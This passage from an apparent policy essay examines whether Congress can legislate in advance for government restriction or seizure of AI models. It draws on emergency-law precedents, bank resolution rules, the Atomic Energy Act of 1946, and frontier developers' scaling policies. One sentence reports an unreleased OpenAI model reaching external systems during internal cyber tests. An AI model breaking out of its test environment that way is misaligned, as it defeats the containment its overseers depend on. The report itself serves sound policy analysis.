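*Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) is the main precedent on the other side. As part of a settlement with Iran, which had held more than 50 Americans hostage for over 14 months, President Ronald Reagan suspended claims that Americans were pursuing against Iran in American courts. The Supreme Court upheld the suspension, relying on the "general tenor" of Congress's legislation and on Congress's long acceptance of presidents settling such claims. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting in the tariff case, stressed that the 1981 Court had found no specific authorization for the suspension in either statute the president cited.

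Silence from Congress therefore helps a president who improvises, and probably helps more each time. If the Commerce Department withdrew a model every year with a letter like the June 2026 one, and Congress never objected, government lawyers would eventually argue that Congress had accepted the practice. A ladder would make that argument difficult, since Congress would have said how it wanted officials to withdraw models. The majority in the tariff case also called *Dames & Moore* "exceedingly narrow", so that precedent may not apply far beyond the settlement of foreign claims.

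Judges also tend to defer to presidents on national security. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), the Supreme Court held that the general authorization of force after September 11 covered the military detention of an American citizen who had fought alongside the Taliban, although the authorization did not mention detention. The *Youngstown* opinions leave room for such deference. Justice Harold Burton wrote that the steel strike was not comparable to an "imminent invasion or threatened attack", and he did not decide what a president could do in such a case. Jackson would have given the president wide latitude to use force "against the outside world", but no such latitude to use it in a lawful dispute between a company and its workers.

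A president seizing an AI developer would try to show that the seizure fell on the right side of Jackson's line. If Chinese agents were copying the company's weights, the government would describe custody as defence against a foreign power, and it might be right. That description would be harder to defend if the company had merely refused a contract term. Presidents sometimes win in the third category. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Court let the president disregard a statute about how passports should describe Jerusalem, because the president alone has the power to recognize foreign states. A ladder that governed how commanders used models the military already owned might face a similar objection. Limits on taking a private company's property are much safer, because the Court in 1952 called such takings a job for "the Nation's lawmakers".

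### The tariff ruling of 2026

The latest test of a stretched emergency statute concerned the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), one of the general powers that an improvising government might use on AI. The Act lets the president "regulate" importation during an emergency but does not mention tariffs. In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used the Act to tax imports from nearly every country. The total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145% at one point. On February 20, 2026 the Supreme Court held, six to three, that the Act does not authorize tariffs (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers*, 2026).

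The six agreed that the text gives no such power. Three of them, Chief Justice John Roberts, Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett, also applied the "major questions" doctrine, under which a president who claims an extraordinary power must show clear authorization from Congress. They refused to make an exception for emergency statutes. The other three thought ordinary interpretation was enough. Kavanaugh doubted that the doctrine now governs foreign affairs, since by his count six of the nine justices would not apply it there.

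The February ruling is somewhat encouraging for AI developers, because it gives judges good reason to be sceptical of the argument that a developer's foreign shareholders bring the whole company within IEEPA. But the government had conceded in that case that presidents have no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime, and it would not concede that they lack inherent power to protect military secrets. The majority also declined to say how far the power to "regulate" importation extends.

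Trump could no longer use IEEPA to impose tariffs, but he kept much of the policy. Within hours he imposed replacement tariffs under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. Kavanaugh had listed that section and four other provisions in his dissent. Section 122 limits tariffs to 15% and 150 days, whereas the president had claimed a power under IEEPA with no limit on amount or duration. If a court ruled against one improvised measure on AI, officials would probably look for another statute, and how much it constrained them would depend on what Congress had written into it.

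The ruling also came late. Two toy makers sued on April 22, 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. The Supreme Court's docket on SCOTUSblog shows that the justices refused to speed up the case that June and agreed in September to hear it. When they ruled, ten months after the suit began, the government had already collected more than $130 billion. *Youngstown* took only 55 days from seizure to judgment, but the government held the mills for almost all of that time. Even that pace would have been too slow for the June controls on Anthropic's models.

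A seizure is harder to undo than a tariff, which the government can refund, although Kavanaugh expected the refunds to be a "mess". The government cannot make engineers forget what they learned from a seized model or bring back researchers who resigned. Early orders from trial judges therefore matter more to a developer than a final victory, and they can come quickly. Anthropic won one against the Pentagon within about a month. A ladder could shorten the wait further by sending challenges to a named court with a deadline, and could make any seizure lapse unless Congress approved it within a few weeks. Frankfurter expressly left open whether a president could carry out a short seizure of that kind even without a statute.

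### When the government fails to act

Courts offer much less help when the government chooses not to act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should normally not review an agency's decision not to enforce the law, unless the statute gives the agency guidelines to follow. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), it held that judges can compel an agency to act only where the law requires a specific action. A citizen who is merely worried about a dangerous model also usually lacks standing to sue.

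The wording of the ladder can make it easier to enforce. If the law says that an official "may" halt a model that poses an unacceptable risk, a court will almost never order a halt. But if it says that the official "shall" issue a decision within ten days of a specified test result, a judge can at least order the official to decide. Congress could let a competitor bound by the same trigger sue for that order, since a competitor that had complied would have a concrete loss to show.

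### Closing the other routes

Congress could enact a complete ladder and still leave the older powers in place, because judges rarely hold that a new statute has implicitly repealed an old one and try to give effect to both. A president who found that the ladder's trigger had not been met could then use export controls and claim to be acting with Congress's authorization, in Jackson's first category. The argument from *Youngstown* would apply only if a court decided that the older statute did not authorize the action.

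The usual remedy is an exclusivity clause. Officials could restrict or take custody of a model because of its capabilities only under the ladder, and the clause would list the older statutes they could no longer use for that purpose. It would have covered the June letter, but officials could evade it by citing another reason, such as a contract dispute like Hegseth's with Anthropic. A broader clause, covering any action that takes a model off the market, whatever the reason, would be harder to evade, but it could block an ordinary fraud or antitrust case. Congress might use the broader clause only for the top rungs, where a mistake would be hardest to undo.

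Congress has tried an exclusivity clause before, in a field where presidents claim wide powers. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 made its own procedures and the criminal wiretap laws the "exclusive means" of electronic surveillance within the United States. After the attacks of September 11, President George W. Bush secretly authorized the NSA to bypass them. The press revealed the programme in 2005, and government lawyers argued that Congress had given Bush the power when it authorized military force after the attacks. They said that the clause might otherwise be unconstitutional. A trial judge ruled against the programme in 2006, but an appeals court dismissed the case because the plaintiffs could not prove that the NSA had listened to them. In 2008 Congress rewrote the clause so that only a statute that *expressly* authorized surveillance could add to the exclusive means.

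An AI developer would have less trouble proving its case, because a company knows when officials have taken its weights. It would still want the 2008 wording, since Congress is likely to pass a broad authorization after any disaster, and lawyers will search it for a power over AI companies. A later Congress could override even that wording if its meaning were clear enough. The clause would be useful mainly as an instruction to judges not to find such a power in general language.

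An exclusivity clause would disable powers that the state might need against a danger the drafters did not foresee, so the ladder would have to include a brief emergency power of its own, such as the thirty-day halt without a trigger. Without the clause, however, a president who does not want to meet the ladder's conditions can use export controls, procurement law or the Defense Production Act instead.

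## Have pre-set limits and triggers held in past crises?

However carefully Congress worded an AI ladder's exclusivity clause, a future president could bypass the ladder as President Bush bypassed the surveillance law. Governments have set limits and triggers in advance for decades, in war, budgets and banking, and their record gives some idea of how well an AI ladder would hold.

### Would officials obey emergency law?

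*Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* (Posner and Vermeule, 2009) compares the American responses to September 11 and the financial crash of 2008. Both times, Congress gave the executive large new powers within weeks. Posner and Vermeule think this is practically inevitable, because a frightened public wants quick action, and legislators and judges know too little about the danger to do anything except trust the executive. Their book *The Executive Unbound* (2010) argues that even in ordinary times, law does little to restrain a president, and that public opinion and the prospect of elections restrain him instead. Bush claimed a power to defy statutes after 2001 but deferred to Congress in 2008, a change they attribute mainly to his lost popularity and credibility. If they are right, a developer could better predict what a president will do from his standing with voters than from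 the text of an escalation ladder.

Huq (2012), in *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)*, opens with a scene that fits this theory badly. On September 25, 2008, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson knelt before House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and begged for legislation. He and the chairman of the Federal Reserve had just told congressional leaders that the Fed had reached the limits of its legal authority. Huq argues that law and politics restrain presidents together. For example, Congress stopped President Obama from emptying the prison at Guantánamo Bay by attaching conditions to the defence budget.

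Both sides can find support in the 2008 bailout. The House rejected Paulson's request on September 29, the markets plunged, and four days later Congress passed a version that kept the core of it. Still, Paulson could not spend the $700 billion without that vote. The Fed had needed no vote on September 16, when it used a 1932 statute to lend the insurer AIG $85 billion in exchange for 79.9% of its equity. A trial judge ruled in 2015 that the Fed had no right to take the shares but awarded the shareholders nothing, and an appeals court later threw out their claim. Taking custody of an AI developer's weights would resemble the AIG deal more than the bailout, since officials could take the files first and ask Congress later for the money to run them.

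In *The Emergency Constitution*, the Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman (2004) has more faith in rules, provided they are designed before the panic. He feared that each terrorist attack would produce repressive laws that outlasted the danger. Under his plan, the executive could act alone for a week, or for two if the legislature was not in session. Emergency powers would then lapse unless a majority voted to keep them for two or three months. The next two months would require 60% of the votes, the two after that 70%, and every later renewal 80%. Opposition members would hold most seats on the oversight committees and see every document immediately, so the government could not win renewal votes by hiding its mistakes.

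Ackerman expects the rising majorities to make officials use their powers more cautiously from the start, because they will soon need their opponents' votes. The schedule also lets legislators who have voted for the emergency twice oppose a third renewal without looking soft on terrorism.

Ackerman drew on the Roman Republic, where a consul could appoint a dictator for at most six months but could never appoint himself. By his count, Rome had about ninety dictators in three hundred years, and none overstayed. The limit failed only later, when Sulla and then Caesar, backed by armies, took the title without a time limit. The ban on self-appointment seems the most useful part for AI, because officials would have less to gain from declaring that a trigger had been met if someone else received the powers.

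Vermeule (2006), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, objects that if fear makes legislators give the executive whatever it wants, as Ackerman argues, they are unlikely to enact his scheme, or to keep it once they are frightened. A critic in The New York Review of Books added that the plan would not stop officials from using other legal powers, which an exclusivity clause tries to prevent. AI poses a further problem because the greatest harm may come in the first week, when officials could already copy a model.

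Oren Gross (2003), in *Chaos and Rules*, takes a third position. He would leave the law as it is and accept that officials may sometimes have to break it. An official who does so must admit it openly and ask the public to approve afterwards, as Lincoln did in 1861 when he enlarged the army without authority and then sought Congress's approval. Breaking the law remains risky because the official cannot know whether the public will approve. Gross hopes this will keep emergency measures from becoming part of ordinary law. His model is in effect an escape clause that depends entirely on officials' candour. Commerce's June letter to Anthropic would have failed his test, because officials neither admitted to exceeding the law nor published their reasons.

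### Emergencies that outlast their causes

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act of 1976 to limit the powers a president gains by declaring a national emergency. The Act ended the powers that presidents still held under four old declarations, the earliest from 1933. Under the Act, any new emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and each chamber must meet every six months to consider ending it. The Act sets no real trigger for declaring an emergency because it does not define one.

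Originally, Congress could end an emergency by a vote of both chambers, without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that such "legislative vetoes" were unconstitutional, and two years later Congress changed the law to require a resolution that the president can veto. A president who wants to keep an emergency in force therefore needs the support of only just over a third of one chamber.

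Presidents came to renew emergencies routinely. The one that President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later, and neither chamber of Congress voted on ending any emergency until 2019. That February, President Trump declared an emergency over what he called a "border security and humanitarian crisis" after Congress refused most of the money he wanted for a border wall. Weitzman (2021) examines this emergency in a law review note. Congress voted twice that year to end it, and Trump vetoed both resolutions. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, called on the courts to step in and on Congress to rewrite the statute. The emergency lasted until President Biden ended it on his first day in office.

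This is overreach, and it happened almost entirely by legal means. Temple University's *Permanent Emergency* identifies an "exit problem" in emergency laws generally. They specify who can declare an emergency and how, but are vague about when it must end. The one clear American exception came in April 2023, when Congress passed a resolution ending the Covid emergency and Biden, who had already planned to end it a month later, signed the resolution.

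### The sixty-day clock

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973 over President Nixon's veto. A president who sends forces into "hostilities" must report to Congress within 48 hours and withdraw them after 60 days, or 90 if a safe withdrawal takes longer, unless Congress authorizes the operation. Unlike the National Emergencies Act, this law sets a precise limit and requires the president to stop if Congress does nothing.

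Presidents have avoided the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit mostly by interpreting it so that it did not apply. NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999 lasted 78 days, and President Clinton's lawyers argued that Congress had authorized it by funding it, although the Resolution says that ordinary funding does not count as authorization. When the Libyan campaign reached the limit in May 2011, the Obama administration said the operation did not amount to hostilities, because American forces faced little risk and there were no American troops on the ground. The bombing continued until October. The Trump administration made a similar argument in late 2025 about its strikes on boats that it accused of carrying drugs.

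The War Powers Resolution seems to have some effect, although Posner and Vermeule regard it as a dead letter, according to Law & Liberty's review of *The Executive Unbound*. Huq cites empirical research which found that Congress influences the course of military operations more than legal scholars have recognized, and a president who expects a fight with Congress after 60 days has a reason to plan a short campaign. But the 60-day limit has been much less useful to Congress than its precision suggests, because it depends on the vague word "hostilities." An AI law that limited "custody" of a developer's weights to 60 days would have the same weakness, since officials might say that they had merely secured the files, or that the company was still operating them under supervision.

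### Budgets that cut themselves

Fiscal triggers test whether politicians will enforce a rule when doing so is unpleasant. Members of the euro area agreed to keep annual deficits to 3% of GDP, with enforcement steps ranging from a warning to a fine. By 2003 France had exceeded the limit, and so had Germany, the rules' chief champion in the 1990s. The European Commission asked the finance ministers to move both countries one step closer to sanctions. On November 25 the ministers failed to reach the necessary majority and put the procedure on hold instead. The EU's highest court annulled the suspension in July 2004, but it could not make the ministers vote for the Commission's proposals, and governments loosened the rules in 2005.

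The EU tried to fix the voting problem in 2011. Under the new procedure, a fine that the Commission proposes takes effect unless a large majority of ministers votes against it. In 2016 Spain and Portugal became liable for fines, and the Commission proposed that they pay nothing. Changing the default had moved the decision from the ministers to the Commission, which was just as unwilling to punish a member state.

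The reform of 2011 also added a clause suspending the normal limits in a severe downturn. Governments first activated it in March 2020, then extended it to the end of 2023 because the war in Ukraine had brought an energy crisis. The rules then returned in revised form, and in July 2024 ministers opened deficit procedures against seven countries, including France and Italy. The pandemic was a far greater shock than the slow growth of 2003, yet the rules survived it better, probably because governments could depart from them openly.

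Congress used a harsher device in August 2011. It told a special committee to find at least $1.2 trillion in savings over ten years. If the committee failed, automatic cuts of about the same size, known as sequestration, would fall equally on defence and domestic programmes. To force a deal, Congress chose cuts that each party would hate. The committee still failed, and after a two-month postponement, President Obama ordered about $85 billion of cuts in March 2013.

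So the threat was real, although it did not produce the intended deal. Congress eased the cuts later, in stages. In April, when unpaid leave for air traffic controllers began to delay flights, Congress found money for them within a week. It then raised the spending limits in four agreements between 2013 and 2019. Unlike the European procedure, which had stalled, sequestration took effect, because nobody had to vote for it and the two parties could not agree on how to stop it. A similar default for AI, such as a permit that expires after a failed test, would probably work at first. The developer's customers would then ask for exemptions, and some of them, such as hospitals, would have a good case.

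### A ladder for banks

The American law on failing banks is the closest of these precedents to an escalation ladder. In the 1980s regulators let insolvent savings banks stay open in the hope that they would recover, and the delay added to a taxpayer bill that exceeded $100 billion. Congress responded in 1991 with "prompt corrective action", which sorts banks into five categories by capital. A bank that falls below the top two categories must produce a plan to restore its capital and accept limits on its growth. In the lowest category, where tangible equity is 2% of assets or less, regulators normally have 90 days to put the bank into receivership.

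Regulators closed more than 400 banks between 2008 and 2012, many of them small, and few people outside the affected towns noticed. But the trigger, a fall in a bank's reported capital, often came late. By then, the bank's losses could be so large that the deposit insurance fund also lost a lot of money.

The trigger never operated at Silicon Valley Bank. The bank stayed in the top capital category until its final week because accounting rules let it leave large losses on its bonds out of its reported capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion on March 9, 2023, and California's regulator closed the bank the next morning. The usual procedure would have protected deposits up to $250,000 and left larger depositors to wait for whatever the bank's assets fetched. More than 90% of the deposits were above that limit. On March 12 officials used a statutory exception for systemic risk to protect all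 of them.

Supervisors had seen weaknesses at the bank but acted too slowly, which was forbearance. The rescue lawfully departed from the pre-set rules under an exception that requires two-thirds votes on two boards and the approval of the Treasury Secretary, who must consult the president. Other banks paid for the rescue through a special levy. The exception worked roughly as a well-designed escape clause should, though large depositors at other banks now have some reason to expect the same protection.

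Switzerland had spent years preparing a plan to wind down Credit Suisse by converting its bonds into shares. On the weekend of March 18, 2023, the authorities decided not to use it because they feared it might spread the panic. Instead, they arranged a takeover by the rival bank UBS, and the government issued an emergency ordinance that let the merger go ahead without a shareholder vote. The regulator also wiped out about 16 billion francs of Credit Suisse's riskiest bonds, while shareholders, who normally lose everything before bondholders do, received 3 billion francs in UBS stock. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled that the improvised write-off had no legal basis, and the regulator appealed. Officials could likewise abandon an AI escalation ladder for a private deal if its upper rungs looked too drastic when the time came.

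Officials also improvised in 2008. Law & Liberty's *The Adhoc-racy and the Rule of Law in the 2008 Financial Crisis* criticizes them for never defining clear principles for their rescues, but acknowledges that the public tends to accept improvisation when it works.

### What the cross-country evidence adds

Nine out of ten national constitutions contain emergency provisions. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) checked whether governments had kept to their own constitutions in 853 emergency declarations, and classed 115 of them, about 13%, as unlawful. Autocracies were more likely than democracies to break the rules, and political turmoil led to more unlawful emergencies than natural disasters did.

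Some of their results suggest that adding safeguards to a ladder may backfire. Emergencies were more likely to be unlawful where a second legislative chamber had to approve them. One explanation is that a government facing an extra veto bypasses the procedure, though countries with two chambers differ from others in many ways. In a narrower analysis of 97 emergencies over domestic events, Bjørnskov and colleagues also found more violations where the constitution listed more grounds for an emergency.

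The pandemic reversed one of these patterns. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt 2026) found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies during the pandemic, and that a stronger rule of law went with a *higher* risk. Perhaps democracies had more rules to break when they had to act within days. A good legal tradition did not guarantee compliance in a severe and unfamiliar crisis, and AI could well produce another such crisis. But a government that breaks a rule may still face other checks. *The Bound Executive*, which draws on a survey of more than a hundred countries in 2020, found that courts, legislatures and regional governments often checked national executives, contrary to what one would expect from Posner and Vermeule.

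Broad powers do not clearly produce better results either. Across as many as 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, natural disasters killed more people where the constitution gave the executive greater emergency powers, such as the power to suspend rights or seize property, even after allowing for how many people each disaster affected. The correlation was no stronger when governments had declared an emergency, so it is doubtful that using the powers caused the additional deaths. It still weighs against the assumption that governments with broader powers handle disasters better.

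### The AI companies' own triggers

Frontier developers have made if-then promises about their own conduct, and models have already come close to some of the thresholds. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required stricter safeguards if a model crossed a stated level of dangerous capability, and a pause if the company could not provide them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

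The lower thresholds changed the company's behavior. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The same month, it narrowed the security standard for that level, according to its revision log (Anthropic, 2026). The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control, and the revision extended this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. The company called the revision minor, but insiders are an obvious route for stealing a model. In an earlier entry, the company admits that it finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. The next version of the policy extended the interval to six months.

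The higher thresholds proved harder to keep. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but that it was becoming difficult to rule this out with confidence. Two weeks later it replaced the policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the old version had committed the company to pause development if its safeguards fell short. The new one separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and replaces some of the hard commitments with published goals and regular risk reports.

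Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not confidently say they were safe, but the results did not prove them dangerous. A slower laboratory trial was also ambiguous. Washington had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules. Some safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. The research organization RAND had judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was not yet possible and would probably need help from the national security community. The company also cited "heightened competition" in a press statement reported by Firstpost.

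Many critics considered this a broken promise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic could not. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that people should judge each revision on its merits, and that it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons but not hard to change every policy. A LessWrong commenter replied that Anthropic had always said it might revise the policy as it learned more, but had never said that the policy depended on what other companies did.

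The commenter is right to distinguish between correcting a badly drawn threshold and giving way to pressure from competitors. Learning that a threshold was badly drawn is a reason to redraw it, and a government with an escalation ladder would face the same difficulty. Competitive pressure was foreseeable in 2023, so giving way to it is ordinary time inconsistency. A statute that bound every American developer would remove much of that pressure, but not the pressure from China.

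OpenAI gave itself an escape clause in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that this could cover even a model with "critical" risk, whereas the company had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium". According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI alone decides whether it has met them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also criticized the company for not yet specifying its response to the highest thresholds. Anthropic had likewise left its top levels largely undefined.

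In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal cyber tests, and it used the time to strengthen its safeguards and prepare a new framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A developer may therefore pause for its own reasons when its written rules are out of date, but the outsiders who benefit could not have counted on the pause beforehand.

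### How the rules gave way

| Limit or trigger | What happened | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act | Presidents renewed emergencies and vetoed attempts to end them | Overreach |
| War Powers Resolution | Lawyers reinterpreted its key terms | Overreach |
| Euro deficit procedure, 2003 | Ministers did not vote for the next step | Forbearance |
| Euro escape clause, 2020 | Governments suspended the limits, then restored them | Permitted departure |
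| Sequestration | Cuts began, and Congress later softened them | Forbearance |
| Silicon Valley Bank | The trigger missed the danger; officials used an exception | Forbearance, then permitted departure |
| Credit Suisse | Officials replaced the plan with an emergency merger | Both |
| Anthropic's pause commitment | The company withdrew it before a clear test | Forbearance |

Officials in this list rarely defied a rule openly. They usually found a convenient reading of it, used an exception or changed the text, and most of them could point to some legal authority. That counts against the claim that law is irrelevant in a crisis, since people who ignore a rule do not bother to reinterpret it. It also means that an escalation ladder is most likely to fail where its wording is vaguest.

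Presidents tended to exceed limits on their power, while people with a duty to impose a burden on someone powerful tended not to carry it out. A ladder contains both kinds of rule, so its designers have to guard against both failures. Defaults helped only when reversing them required the agreement of someone with a different interest. Sequestration met that condition, but the yearly expiry of a national emergency does not, because the president both benefits from the emergency and decides whether to renew it.

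These cases are well known partly because they went badly, which makes pre-set rules look weaker than they are. Successes attract less attention, such as a president deciding against declaring an emergency or a small bank raising new capital because a regulator's deadline was approaching. In the cross-country data, about 87% of emergency declarations were lawful. That figure is biased in the other direction, because it includes many floods and earthquakes in which governments had little reason to break the rules, as well as constitutions so permissive that a government could hardly violate them. Routine compliance is probably the better guide for reporting and testing, which would operate every month in ordinary conditions. The top rungs would be used only in a severe crisis, and the famous failures may be representative of how rules hold up then.

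## What does the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 show about legislating control in advance?

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 covered a technology that the public had known about for one year and that nobody yet sold, whereas wars, deficits and failing banks were already familiar when governments wrote rules for them. People who discuss a government takeover of AI often draw comparisons with the atomic bomb, and the Act is the closest the United States has come to settling state control of an industry before the industry existed.

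### Ten months of argument

In May 1945, two months before the first atomic test, Secretary of War Henry Stimson set up a committee to recommend a postwar law. According to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of nuclear secrecy rules, two War Department lawyers then wrote a bill that built on a draft by the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant. President Truman endorsed the bill on October 3, and Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced it.

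The May–Johnson bill would have given a new commission custody of all materials, plants, patents and technical information connected with atomic energy. In some circumstances, military officers could have held the commission's two most powerful jobs. Anyone who broke the commission's security rules would have risked ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

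May allowed one day of hearings, with witnesses close to the War Department, including General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the army's wartime programme to build the bomb. Many of the project's own scientists in Chicago and Oak Ridge were furious. They had put up with army control during the war but didn't want it in peacetime, and they pointed out that the commission could use its secrecy rules to hide its mistakes. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes how they opened an office in Washington, won over groups from the League of Women Voters to the Farm Bureau, and got a second day of hearings. Other scientists, including Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and (with some misgivings) Robert Oppenheimer, found the bill acceptable. But a senator stalled the bill, and Truman withdrew his support.

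Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement bill on December 20. He proposed a commission of full-time civilians and wanted to leave basic science free of secrecy. According to Atomic Archive, Groves objected to the weak security, the small military role and civilian custody of the bombs. Early in 1946, news broke of Soviet atomic spying in Canada and the United States. Senators gave up on separating open science from secret technique, which one witness had told them would be very difficult, and put both under control. They also added a committee through which the armed forces could press their views.

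The House passed the bill on July 20 by 265 votes to 79, Truman signed it on August 1, and the Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Manhattan Project at the start of 1947. Wendell Furry, a physicist who had lobbied for civilian control, thought the final text only appeared to provide it, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic*. Congress had legislated ahead of the industry, but a spy scare shaped the result. An escalation ladder for AI could change in the same way if an alarming incident occurred while its bill was in committee.

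### What Congress put under state control

The US Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) centred on "fissionable material", mainly plutonium and enriched uranium, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. It made the Atomic Energy Commission the owner of all such material in the country, whoever had made it. After sixty days, nobody else could possess any without the commission's permission.

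The commission also owned every plant that could make the material, except research facilities that it judged too small to produce enough for a bomb "within a reasonable period of time". Companies such as Union Carbide operated the commission's plants under contract. Private landowners could keep uranium ore in the ground, but they generally needed a licence to sell or ship it once they had dug it up.

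Newman and Miller's *Patents and Atomic Energy* calls the patent section the Act's bitterest collision between security and private property. Congress banned new patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for making fissionable material, and revoked existing ones with compensation. For peaceful inventions, the commission could declare that a patent affected the public interest and let licensed companies use it for a reasonable royalty. An owner who thought the commission had offered too little for a patent or other property could collect half the offer at once and sue for the rest. A similar rule would be useful in an AI escalation ladder, because the takeover could proceed and the owner could receive part of the payment while the price was in dispute.

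Congress created a new category of secrets called "restricted data", which covered all data about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. Officials have to classify other government secrets, but restricted data is "born classified", meaning that it is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In principle, a private inventor could lack the clearance to keep their own notes. Spies who meant to injure the United States could face the death penalty. In March 1950 the commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine complied and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed.

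Four bodies shared the work of supervision:

| Body | Members | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission | Five civilians, whom the president could dismiss only for cause | Owned and ran the programme |
| General Advisory Committee | Nine civilians | Gave scientific and technical advice |
| Military Liaison Committee | Officers of the War and Navy Departments | Could object to a decision and, if a service secretary agreed, have the president settle it |
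| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | Nine senators and nine representatives | Had a right to be "fully and currently informed", and handled all atomic bills |

The Joint Committee partly solved the problem of secret evidence that the June letter to Anthropic raised, because its eighteen members could both see the secrets and change the law.

### In what sense was this control in advance?

The government had built the bomb project itself, so it did not have to seize it. The army had spent about $2 billion under wartime powers, and most members of Congress did not know what they were paying for. For the bomb, the Act came after the improvisation and moved an existing state monopoly from military to civilian control.

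The Act closed atomic energy to private business before there was a civilian industry to take over, much like banning construction on Kydland and Prescott's flood plain before anyone has built a house. Congress wrote in the opening section that nobody could yet determine the social and economic effects of atomic energy, and that any legislation would "necessarily be subject to revision". Inventors lost some patents, but no company lost its main business and no investor could complain of a broken promise, so the monopoly was easy to enact. But because the Act hardly promised private owners any restraint, it is weak evidence about whether a state will keep such a promise.

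The Act contained two triggers, and both led to less control. Under Section 7, whenever the commission judged that a civilian use of atomic energy had practical value, it had to report to the president, who would pass the report to Congress. After Congress had then been in session for ninety days, the commission could license that use unless a new law forbade it. Under Section 10, the United States could share industrial information with other countries once Congress had declared that effective international safeguards existed.

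Neither trigger in the Act opened the field. With narrow exceptions, the commission could not license any activity that produced fissionable material, even as a by-product. An ordinary uranium reactor makes plutonium as it runs, so no company could have owned a full-sized power reactor of that kind even if officials had followed every step of Section 7. The safeguards in Section 10 depended on an international agreement that the Cold War made unattainable. Congress eventually changed the statute without waiting for either condition to be met. The drafters were able and had spent months learning physics, but they still wrote a trigger that could not serve its main purpose.

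### A promise that Congress had never seen

Roosevelt and Churchill secretly agreed at Quebec in August 1943 to pool their work on the bomb. They also agreed that neither country would use the bomb against the other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. In September 1944 they agreed, again in secret, to continue full collaboration after Japan's defeat. In November 1945 Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada initialled a memorandum promising "full and effective cooperation".

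*Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman* (Acheson, 1946) reported that by the following spring the three governments were arguing about what those words meant. In April the British proposed to base their cooperation on the minutes of a joint committee. According to a later account by the US State Department, the Americans answered that this would alter the Quebec terms, so they would have to report it under the United Nations Charter, which requires members to register their treaties. The promise had been easy to make because it was secret, and that secrecy now made it hard to repair.

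The Act then ended the cooperation. Under Section 8, an international agreement overrode the Act only if it was made after the Act and approved by the Senate or Congress. British scientists lost access to papers they had written. In January 1947 Britain decided to build its own bomb. Congress did not learn of the wartime agreement until that year, according to the International Churchill Society (2013).

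University of Toronto Libraries' *December 1953-January 1954* recounts that Churchill believed Congress had passed the Act because Washington did not know how closely Britain and the United States had worked together. He may have been right about some members. But when the Joint Committee learned of this in May 1947, it did not try to restore the partnership. Its members were angry that Britain had a veto over American use of the bomb, and by January 1948 the administration had persuaded Britain to give it up.

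The US Congress allowed a narrow exchange of information in *Public Law 235* (1951) and a somewhat wider one in 1954. Close cooperation on weapons resumed only in 1958, after Britain had tested its own hydrogen bomb and had something to offer.

The president's secret assurance therefore did not restrain Congress, which did not know about it. An AI developer that relies on private understandings with officials, such as the unpublished testing framework of August 2026, is in much the same position as Britain was in 1945. It also has less bargaining power, because it lacks Britain's option of building its own nuclear weapons.

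### Truman and the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and some American scientists and officials called for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, a weapon perhaps a thousand times as powerful. In October, all eight members present at the General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, advised against a crash programme. Six of them thought the United States should never make such a bomb, which they feared could become "a weapon of genocide". The commissioners also opposed the crash programme, by three to two.

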